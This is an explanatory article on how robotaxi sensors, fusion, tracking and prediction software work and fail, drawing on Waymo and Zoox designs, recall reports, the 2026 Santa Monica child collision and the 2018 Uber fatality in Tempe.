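Waymo's sixth-generation system has far fewer sensors than the fifth. Waymo lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, along with microphones that pick up sirens. Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’* gives the previous generation's count as 29 cameras and five lidars, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* puts the reduction in the total at 42%. These figures are consistent if the fifth generation also had six radars, for a total of 40 sensors then and 23 now. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that since August 2026, all of Waymo's riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles have been able to travel in the Ojai, a van that carries the new system.

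Waymo attributes the smaller number of cameras to a new 17-megapixel image sensor. This is plausible, because a 17-megapixel image has about 46% more pixels across than an 8-megapixel image of the same shape, so one camera can cover a view nearly 50% wider with the same sharpness. The company also says that short-range lidars back up the cameras near the car, where centimetre accuracy matters, and that built-in cleaning systems keep the lenses clear. Waymo's own assessment is that the change did not reduce safety.

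Waymo also says that the sixth-generation sensors provide overlapping views all around the car "up to 500 meters away, day and night". The announcement doesn't give a separate range for each sensor and direction. At 500 metres, lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart land 1.75 metres from each other, so a car might receive one point per row or none. Long range helps a self-driving car on a motorway spot stopped traffic. But a vehicle approaching from behind 20 m/s faster than the self-driving car needs 25 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a truck that starts to reverse from six metres away is already within range of every sensor facing it.

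Amazon's Zoox arranges its sensors differently, in identical pods at the four corners of its robotaxi. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) gives each pod's field of view as 270 degrees. The Robot Report adds that the pods on Zoox's test vehicles include long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat, as well as lidar and ordinary cameras. The robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and it began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

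Each pod has a 270-degree view because, at the corner of a rectangular vehicle, the body blocks only a quarter of the circle. Both front pods have a clear view of an object directly ahead. The rear left pod also has a clear view past the left side of the vehicle, so three pods cover an object off the front left corner. This agrees with Zoox's claim that at least two pods, and often three, cover every area around the vehicle. If dirt or a fault disables one pod, at least one other pod still covers each direction.

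Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* gives a sensing range of more than 150 metres in all directions. A car approaching 20 m/s faster than the robotaxi would cover 150 metres in 7.5 seconds. That is less warning than Waymo claims, but several times as long as an emergency stop from 30 mph takes. The brochure also says that the vehicle can see "around corners". A sensor at the front corner gets a view down a side street before a person sitting further back would, although it still needs a direct line of sight. Unlike an ordinary car, the robotaxi can travel at full speed in either direction, so its rear coverage has to be as good as its front coverage.

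### Combining the measurements

Sensor fusion combines these different kinds of data into one picture. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera can detect a stop sign, and lidar can show that the sign is flat against a shop window and therefore a reflection. In another example from the same account, a self-driving truck's cameras and radar detect slowing traffic far ahead on a motorway. The truck begins to slow down, and lidar refines the picture as the traffic gets closer.

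Software can detect objects separately in each sensor's data and then merge the lists, or it can combine the data first and detect objects once. Combining the data first lets a faint radar echo and a blurred shape in an image reinforce each other when neither would be convincing alone, but it requires the data to line up in space and time.

Coordinating the sensors' timing is difficult. Fan, Zuo and colleagues at Zoox (2025) describe the company's method in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*. The lidars turn ten times a second, and each camera takes its picture as the laser beams sweep past the edge of its view, so both record the same scene at nearly the same moment. The radars run on their own schedule to avoid interfering with one another. Because they return so few points, the software merges the last second of radar data into one cloud. It shifts each lidar and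 radar point to allow for the car's movement since the sensor recorded it. A neural network then processes each kind of data separately, merges the results and produces a box around each object, with a position, size, heading and speed.

In a 30-minute recording from a busy area, Fan and colleagues found that camera or lidar data still sometimes arrived one frame (a tenth of a second) late. At 30 mph the car covers 1.3 metres in that time, so the lidar outline of a parked van no longer lines up with the van in the camera image. When the researchers delayed every camera image by a tenth of a second, a network trained on perfectly aligned data found 46% of the cars in the test set, down from 75%, and 6% of the pedestrians, down from 38%.

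With no camera data, the same network found 70% of the cars and 38% of the pedestrians, so late images were much worse than none. Including a small proportion of deliberately misaligned examples in the training reversed most of the loss, bringing the figures with late images back to 74% and 34%. Fan and colleagues suggest using late data only if the delay is no more than about 150 milliseconds. Ignoring the lidar reduced detection far more than ignoring the cameras. These percentages apply to a network that examines one frame at a time on a private test set. A car gets many chances to detect the same pedestrian, so the figures do not show how many it would miss on the road.

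Waymo's system also fuses the data early, and does so over time. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component, the sensor fusion encoder, which identifies objects from camera, lidar and radar data so that the car can react quickly. A slower model, trained on images and language, handles scenes that need more interpretation. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows both feeding a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own driving actions.

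### Tracking vehicles, including hidden ones

Detection produces a new set of boxes several times a second, and the tracker links the boxes from one set to the next. For each object already being tracked, it predicts the current position, looks for a detection nearby, and uses that detection to correct its estimate.

The tracker predicts each car's position because cars move between sweeps. A car closing at 20 m/s is two metres nearer in each sweep, which in dense traffic could put it close to where another car was in the previous one. If the tracker already has the car's speed, it searches in the right place. Radar helps by supplying a speed from the first detection.

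Many trackers use a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing a prediction against a new measurement. In the simplest case, the measurement gets the weight

K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. Suppose the tracker predicts that a truck is 20 metres away, with a typical error of half a metre, and lidar measures 19.4 metres with a typical error of 10 centimetres. K is then 0.96, and the new estimate is 19.42 metres. If the measurement came from a pair of cameras with a typical error of half a metre, K would be 0.5 and the tracker would settle on 19.7 metres. A less accurate sensor thus makes the tracker slower to accept that something has changed.

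A single detection may be a false echo, so many tracking systems act on a new object only after they have detected it two or three times. At ten sweeps a second, this delays the response by one or two tenths of a second.

When a passing van hides a motorcycle, the tracker has no new measurements, but it can keep tracking the motorcycle by prediction alone. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a car that overtakes a slow truck on a motorway and disappears behind it. The system keeps in memory that the car may be there before trying to change lanes.

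This memory becomes unreliable within seconds. If the hidden vehicle might be braking or accelerating at up to 2 m/s², its position is uncertain by one metre either way after one second, four metres after two and nine metres after three. It may also have turned off the road. Keeping old tracks for too long makes the car brake for vehicles that have gone, but dropping them too soon leaves the system with no record of how a reappearing vehicle was moving.

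A self-driving car with sensors on every side keeps updating its tracks of objects behind and beside it at the same time as those in front. When Waymo introduced its fifth-generation system, it said that a decade of testing had shown the benefit of radar with a "persistent view" of the car's entire surroundings. A human driver can remember a van seen in the mirror, but can't update its position until the next glance. When the delivery truck starts to reverse, the system has already measured the room behind the car, while a driver would have to turn round to check.

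### From the sensor to the planner

The software then uses the tracked objects to decide what the car should do. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox's own account published by CleanTechnica, names five functions: localization (working out where the vehicle is), perception, prediction, planning and control. The planner receives each object's position, speed and predicted path, and chooses a path for the car. The control software converts that path into steering and braking.

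Every stage adds latency. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Detailed public figures come mainly from Autoware, an open-source driving system. One of its standard benchmarks measures how long data takes to get from the front and rear lidars to the software that estimates whether a collision is coming. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that this took less than 100 milliseconds with the usual methods of scheduling the computer's tasks, and less than 25 milliseconds in the worst case with better methods.

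These numbers are weak evidence of how quickly a robotaxi reacts. The benchmark in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) imitates Autoware's workload but ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports measurements from a full-size Level 4 vehicle, but they exclude the time the sensors took to capture their data and the time the brakes or steering took to start moving.

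When a truck starts to move, the lidar may take up to a tenth of a second to sweep past it again and record the movement, or half that on average. If the tracker needs a second sweep to confirm the movement, that adds another tenth, and processing might add up to a tenth more. The brakes therefore receive a command after roughly a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels a little over three metres. An attentive driver takes about 0.6 seconds to react, even when the danger is sudden and obvious. The estimate for the car assumes that the system acts as soon as it has confirmed the movement. Waiting to see how far the truck driver means to back up could easily take longer than all the other delays combined.

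Companies also add a second, simpler system in case the main one fails. Zoox has a separate collision checker with its own perception software, which can intervene if the planned path looks unsafe. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes independent emergency braking that covers only the road ahead. Waymo's backup systems monitor the road behind the car as well as in front, and the company says they can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. Braking does not help a car already stopped behind a reversing truck, and only the main system can sound the horn or move the car out of the way.

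## What the sensors still fail to detect

Sensors may miss an object because a parked van hides it, because rain, fog, glare or dirt weakens the signal, or because the object is too thin or reflects too little to produce a clear signal. Sometimes the sensors detect an object well enough, but the software mislabels it or treats it as unimportant. Extra sensors help most with weak signals and thin objects, but do little about hidden objects or software mistakes.

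### Objects hidden behind other objects

Overlapping sensors remove the blind spots that the car's own body creates. But a steel van blocks light, laser pulses and radio waves, and because all the sensors are on the same car, the van hides much the same patch of road from each of them.

A parked van can hide a pedestrian from a car's sensors until the car is very close. Suppose the car's roof sensor will pass two metres to the side of the van, and a pedestrian is about to step out half a metre beyond the van's far end. While she is half a metre back from the line of the van's side, the sensor can detect her only once it is within two metres of the van's far end. When she is ten centimetres back from that line, the sensor can detect her from ten metres away, a distance the car covers in 1.1 seconds at 20 mph. If the car passes one metre further from the van, that distance increases to 15 metres.

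A collision of this kind happened on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, went round the front of that vehicle and hurried across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but it hit her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She reported minor injuries.

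According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second before the human driver.

The comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph. The table shows what happens at other speeds if the car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the human takes 0.25 seconds longer, and the girl comes into view about 5.4 metres away each time. These figures are rough calculations from Waymo's published speeds, not a reconstruction of the crash.

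| Speed on approach | Self-driving car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at about 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph (the actual speed) | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive person who had already slowed to 12 mph before the child appeared would therefore have done better than the Waymo. The safety researcher Philip Koopman makes essentially this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that models like Waymo's begin when the child becomes visible, so they leave out whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand, and that a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that a careful driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings,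 a former NHTSA safety adviser, asks for the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. A researcher quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* points out that many people speed in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. Waymo's claim about reactions is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing that queue. The table suggests that a difference of 2 mph may have decided the outcome.

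NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school showed appropriate caution. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause, and neither it nor Waymo's statement mentions any change to the software.

### Getting round an obstructed view

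Slowing down is the most dependable remedy because it works whatever is behind the van and needs no new equipment. A car that slows from 25 to 12 mph takes about ten seconds longer to pass 100 metres of parked vehicles, so the software has to determine which rows justify the delay, as those outside a school at drop-off time clearly do.

Mounting the sensors higher does little to reveal people close behind another car. A sensor two metres above the road, with a view over a 1.5-metre-tall car ten metres away, can detect only what rises above 1.45 metres at a point one metre beyond the car. Raising the sensor to three metres lowers that height to 1.35 metres, about the height of a nine-year-old. A high sensor is more useful for detecting a bus two vehicles ahead.

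Radar can sometimes detect hidden objects. Its radio waves can pass under a parked van and bounce off a pedestrian's legs, or reach the pedestrian by reflecting off a wall across the street. But the echo is weak, and because its path is indirect, the software may put the pedestrian in the wrong place. Such an echo might justify easing off the accelerator, but a car that braked hard for every one would brake for many false alarms.

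Vehicles could also send each other messages about what their sensors detect. In Santa Monica, a camera on the side of the girl's car could have detected her as she got out. At 17 mph, one second of extra warning would have given the Waymo another 7.6 metres, more than its stopping distance at that speed. But both vehicles need compatible equipment, few cars on American roads send such messages, and the receiving car's software has to check whether the messages are trustworthy.

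### Rain, fog, glare and dirt

Fog weakens both the outgoing lidar pulse and the returning echo. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light. If visibility is 50 metres and the fog affects laser light about as much as visible light, 5% of the pulse reaches a car 50 metres away, and 5% of the reflected light returns to the sensor. The echo is then 1/400 as strong as in clear air. From 20 metres it is about 1/11 as strong, and from six metres about half, so fog would hardly hide the reversing delivery truck from lidar.

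Droplets and snowflakes also reflect laser light. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists the combined effects as weaker echoes, clutter from the weather, and fewer points on real objects. The spray behind a lorry can look like a solid object, and a car that brakes for it may surprise the driver behind. Software can delete stray points, but a filter strict enough to remove all the snow may also remove a cable or a distant cyclist.

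Cameras lose contrast in fog, and a low sun can saturate part of the image. Both affect radar much less. Its wavelength is hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Mud splashed on a lens travels with the car, so it blocks or blurs the same part of the view until something cleans it off.

Bad weather also makes backup sensors less useful, because it can impair several at once. If two sensors each miss an object once in 100 times, and for unrelated reasons, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If they miss it for the same reason, such as slush covering both, they can both miss it as often as once in 100 times. Two sensors of different kinds, such as a camera and a radar, are less likely to fail together than two cameras.

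*RAF* (2026), a study of detection in bad weather, added lidar to an existing detector that used cameras and radar. In bad weather, this raised the detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding cameras to detectors that already used lidar and radar always helped in normal weather, but sometimes lowered the score in bad weather because the obscured images misled the software.

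These scores compare sets of sensors in the same bad weather, so they don't measure how much the weather reduced performance. The researchers also discarded the radar's height measurements to suit the older detector, which may have lowered the camera-and-radar score.

Detection losses from bad weather are hard to measure. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a study of lidar in winter driving, found that detection can improve with heavier snowfall, and concludes that the complexity of the objects affects the results more than the surroundings do. If the recordings made in heavy snow happen to contain easier objects, the score can rise even though the sensor is working less well. A fair test would compare the same objects on the same street with and without snow.

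None of the Waymo recalls described below was attributed to a sensor obscured by weather or dirt. That may be because the cleaning systems and backups work, or because Waymo keeps its cars off the road in conditions those systems could not handle. The company has had serious trouble with flooded roads, but there the car had detected the water.

### Thin and weakly reflecting objects

A chain across a driveway is hard to detect even on a clear day. In a typical lidar with layers of beams 0.4 degrees apart, the layers are 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres. A level chain two centimetres thick can hang between two layers and return no points. In the camera images of Waymo's public dataset, the chain would be about two pixels tall at that distance. It also gives only a faint radar echo, with the same apparent speed as the road, the kerb and other stationary objects.

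An object's surface also affects whether lidar detects it. Matt black paint absorbs most of a laser pulse, and a polished or wet surface at an angle reflects the pulse away from the sensor.

Waymo's cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) says that NHTSA had cited seven of them and that Waymo told the agency about nine more. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo repaired with a software update. The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, but does not give the number of each, so people outside Waymo and NHTSA cannot tell how often the sensors were at fault.

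Waymo released the corrected software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December. According to Waymo, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA, which had described some of the objects the cars hit as clearly visible, closed its investigation in July 2025.

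The problem continued that same month, when a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a car park, then moved forward at 2 mph and hit it, according to the company's report to the agency, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car had detected the barrier, since it stopped for it, so better sensors would not have prevented the collision.

Another report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut describes a more dangerous collision. Shortly before midnight one night in April 2026, a Waymo travelling at 32 mph in Atlanta hit a fallen utility line that was hanging across the road. To stop in time from that speed, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds must detect the line from at least 17 metres away. If the line was one centimetre thick, it would have been little more than one pixel tall in the dataset's images at that distance. The software update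 may not have been meant to cover fallen cables, but they are at least as hard to detect as chains.

### Objects detected but misjudged

Self-driving software must decide what the car can safely drive through, because braking for every plastic bag and puff of steam would be hazardous. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system could give such a pole a "low damage score". The report doesn't define the term, which presumably means an estimate of the harm a collision would do.

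The sensors had no obvious difficulty detecting the pole. At five metres, a pole 25 centimetres wide would return hundreds of points to a typical lidar. According to the recall report, a collision required three conditions besides the mistaken score: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and no other nearby object would have made the car steer clear. In ordinary driving down the middle of the alley, the mistaken score might never have caused a collision.

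Waymo changed the software and the maps in all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June. The new map edges protect the car only from poles on the map, so the software change matters more in unfamiliar places. Koopman asked in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) how a low score for utility poles had got through reviews, simulation and road testing. NHTSA cited this recall too when it closed its investigation in July 2025, which suggests that the agency was satisfied with the repair.

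Neither lidar nor radar can readily measure the depth of water on a flooded road. Still water reflects a slanting laser beam away from the car, so a flood may appear in the lidar's point cloud as a patch with no points. Sensors can use this patch to find the water's edge, but not its depth. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

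Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles, but at first the company only restricted where and when they could drive in conditions likely to cause flooding. A month later, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The Next Web reported that the water had risen before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert. Restrictions that depend on forecasts and alerts cannot help when flooding starts before a warning, so the car then has to rely on its own systems.

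During a San Francisco storm in November 2026, by contrast, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several others also held up traffic, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping is much safer than driving into a creek, but the car still could not identify which water it could get past. Human drivers often judge this by watching the vehicle in front.

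Roadworks caused similar errors. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, and by the end of June it had updated the software to recognise these zones better and slow down in them.

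Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in July the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry that driverless vehicles had failed to recognise and respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Most of these are bright, and people put flares and cones on the road to attract attention.

Software repairs reach a whole fleet within weeks, but they don't always work. Waymo issued one in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, but most of the incidents reported to NHTSA came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. When a car mislabels an object, it has more trouble predicting where the object will go, which contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

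## Why reversing and swerving are hard to predict

Prediction software uses a vehicle's recent track and a map of the lanes to estimate where the vehicle will go next. Vehicles with the same recent track can go on to do different things, so the software produces several possible paths with a probability for each. For a car approaching a junction, it might give a 70% chance of going straight on, 25% of turning right and 5% of stopping.

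*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) describes a recent predictor of this kind. Its input for each road user is a series of positions, velocities and headings, plus a category such as car or cyclist. The software divides the past into segments of 1.5 seconds and predicts the next segment. It then looks up the lanes and road users near the end of that segment and predicts another from there, repeating this until the path is six seconds long. It builds six paths in parallel, and their probabilities add up to one. On a powerful desktop graphics card, this takes 67 milliseconds per scene.

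### How researchers score predictions

Xu and colleagues tested MoCAR on Argoverse 2, a public benchmark of 250,000 scenes recorded in six cities. The predictor receives five seconds of each scene and must forecast the next six. *HiMAP* (2026) defines the usual measures. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and final displacement error is the distance at the end of the forecast. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the final error exceeds two metres. If a car drives at a steady 10 m/s and the software predicts 9.5 m/s, the final error after six seconds is three metres, the average error is about 1.5 metres, and the case counts as a miss.

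A predictor may submit six paths, and the main scores count only the one that turns out closest.

| MoCAR on Argoverse 2 | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, closest of six paths | 0.62 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
| Test set, most probable path only | 1.61 m | 4.08 m | not given |
| Validation set, heading changes by less than 45° | 0.65 m | 1.07 m | 12% |
| Validation set, heading changes by 45° or more | 1.07 m | 1.99 m | 28% |

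The results in the first row are close to the best on the benchmark, but they overstate the software's accuracy, because a planner cannot identify in advance which of the six paths will be right. The most probable path alone has a final error of more than the width of a lane.

Another Argoverse score adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the closest path. This raises MoCAR's figure from 1.17 to 1.83. A constant p of 19% would produce the same penalty, which is close to the 17% that each path would get if the probability were divided equally among six, so these are not confident forecasts. The ranking can still be useful, because some of the paths may lie close together and share the probability between them.

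The miss rate more than doubled on sharp turns, but these made up only about 12% of the validation set, so they barely affected the overall figure. Two older predictors did even worse on the same turns, with miss rates of 31% and 36%. Most of these turns were presumably at junctions, which at least appear on the map. A truck that backs up in a straight line would probably count among the easy cases because its heading hardly changes, and so would a driver who swerves round a pothole and straightens up.

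### How averages hide rare moves

If one case in 1,000 is a reversing vehicle, a predictor that misses every one has a miss rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than if it had predicted them all correctly. The two-metre threshold hides other failures. If a van backs up 1.5 metres when the software predicted it would stay put, the prediction counts as correct, even if a car was waiting one metre behind the van. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) likewise found failures in particular kinds of scene that the average and final errors did not reveal.

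Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAIL* that training a predictor to reduce its average error favours common, simple moves. MoCAR's training method may add to this, because in each example it corrects the positions of only the closest of the six paths. A path reserved for reversing would rarely be the closest, so the software can probably reduce its error more by using that path for a slightly different forward speed.

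Abrupt manoeuvres are also scarce in the training data, as *AMD* (2025) notes. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search to find difficult scenes in 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs. It picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those scenes, which left about 0.03% of the total. The search had a category for vehicles that cut in, but none specifically for vehicles that reverse.

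Even an ordinary lane change is rare by some definitions. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 difficult nine-second scenes. To define "rare", the researchers ranked the behaviours in an older dataset by frequency and set the cut-off at 80% of the data. Driving straight and ordinary turns dominated, so overtaking and lane changes both counted as rare, and emergency swerves must be far rarer.

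### What a stopped or drifting car reveals

Argoverse 2 records positions ten times a second, so the five-second history of a stationary truck is 50 almost identical positions, whether the driver is waiting at a traffic light, unloading or about to reverse. MoCAR's inputs do not include a vehicle's lights or the angle of its wheels, so its prediction depends on the map, the surrounding traffic and what stopped vehicles did in its training data. Most of those vehicles presumably stayed put or moved forwards.

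A reversing light is the most direct cue that a car is about to reverse, but it is not conclusive. In many automatic cars, the gear selector passes through reverse on its way from park to drive, so the light flashes just before the car drives forwards. Software that reacted to every flash would raise many false alarms, and waiting half a second to rule them out would use up part of the warning time.

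*Robust Detection, Association, and Localization of Vehicle Lights* (2023) proposes detecting a vehicle's lights, working out which are on and passing the result to the predictor. This requires labelled examples. *TLD* (2024), a large dataset of tail lights, has labels for brake lights and turn signals but not for reversing lights.

An empty parking space also makes a reversal more likely. In an example from *ParkPredict* (2020), a study of car parks, a simple filter favoured the nearest spaces ahead of a car and missed the one it was about to reverse into. Two neural networks trained on parking data included the right space in their top three predictions. Even so, a car's next move can remain unclear halfway through a manoeuvre. *ParkPredict+* (2022) shows a car that might have been driving on towards a junction or slowing down to back into a space. The angle of the front wheels would help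 predict the curve of its path, but not whether it was about to go forwards or backwards.

Predictors that receive only boxes, a map and the state of the traffic lights cannot use most of these cues. *MoST* (2024) added information taken directly from camera images and lidar, which significantly improved predictions on Waymo's motion dataset. In principle, such software can learn cues that nobody has labelled if the training data contain enough examples.

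A swerve may come with no advance cue. A driver who swerves round a dog had not decided to do so a second earlier, so nothing about the car could have revealed it. The movement also begins like ordinary drifting. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it crosses the line after about 0.65 seconds. If software ignores the first 25 centimetres of sideways movement because drivers often wander that far, more than half of that time passes before it can detect the swerve.

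The purpose of a swerve may also be unclear. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) reports that Virginia Tech researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when some drivers approached a stopped queue at speed and then moved abruptly into a turning lane. This often looked the same as a near-crash in the sensor data, so the researchers had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm.

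### When a small chance is worth acting on

A planner has to decide what to do about unlikely paths. Goodall gives a simple formula for the expected harm of a manoeuvre:

f(X) = Σ s(x)·P(x|X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of the manoeuvre, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x|X) is its probability if the car carries out the manoeuvre.

As an invented example, suppose a self-driving car pulls up behind a car that has a 2% chance of reversing. If the self-driving car stops close behind, a quarter of reversals end in a bump that costs $1,500, and in the rest the other driver stops in time. If it leaves several metres of extra room, it avoids the bump but delays the traffic behind, which costs 50 cents. It could also stop close and then back away as a precaution, with a 1% chance of hitting a vehicle behind, which would also cost $1,500.

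| What the self-driving car does | Expected cost per stop, 2% chance of reversing | Expected cost per stop, 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stops close and stays there | $7.50 | 4 cents |
| Leaves extra room | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Stops close, then backs away | $15 | $15 |

If the chance of a reversal is 2%, leaving room is clearly best. Over 1,000 stops it costs $500, while stopping close leads to five bumps that cost $7,500 in total. At an ordinary traffic light the chance may be nearer one in 10,000, and then the extra room costs more than it saves. The two options cost the same when the chance is about one in 750. Backing away is cheaper than staying put only if the chance exceeds 4%.

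The right choice therefore depends on accurate probabilities, which current predictors may not supply. Xu, Cheng and Sester evaluated MoCAR's probabilities only for ranking paths, and say the probabilities remain untested for planning. Checking such probabilities takes a lot of data. If one in 10,000 stopped cars reverses, a company needs to record about 100,000 stops to observe ten reversals.

A predictor that allows for more unusual moves also tends to raise more false alarms. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tested predictors on lane changes that drivers made after coming upon a crash. None of these lane changes ended in a collision, so the researchers counted a "false crash" whenever a predicted path ran into another vehicle's actual path. They ran the predictors that involve chance 20 times per case and counted a false crash if it happened in any of those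 runs. The predictor with the most widely scattered paths was more likely to produce a false crash.

Some false alarms are reasonable at the time. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes a model that warns of crashes one second ahead. In one example, the model warned of a crash when a driver changed lanes without enough room, but a gap then opened and the driver accelerated into it safely. The danger was real, but a self-driving car cannot brake hard for every such warning.

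### The pedestrian in Tempe

Uber dealt with false alarms by delaying emergency braking. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed a woman walking across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* covers the crash. The car had a roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras that together covered every direction, and the system reported no sensor failures.

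Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. From there, gentle braking of about 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. But she was pushing a bicycle, and the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what the software predicted instead.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
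| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions, which showed that she was steadily crossing the road. When a label lasted, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Correct labelling might not have been enough, because Uber had not included crossing the road among the possible goals for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her speed, but only if it had kept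 labelling her as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that the software could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

After the delay, the software could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Under those limits, deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s². The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

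The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of operators, and found that drug use may have impaired the pedestrian's judgement.

Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its standard emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off. Using a camera and radar, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensor performance, so these results are probably the best case. Even so, a much simpler set of sensors might have been enough with software that acted on what they detected.

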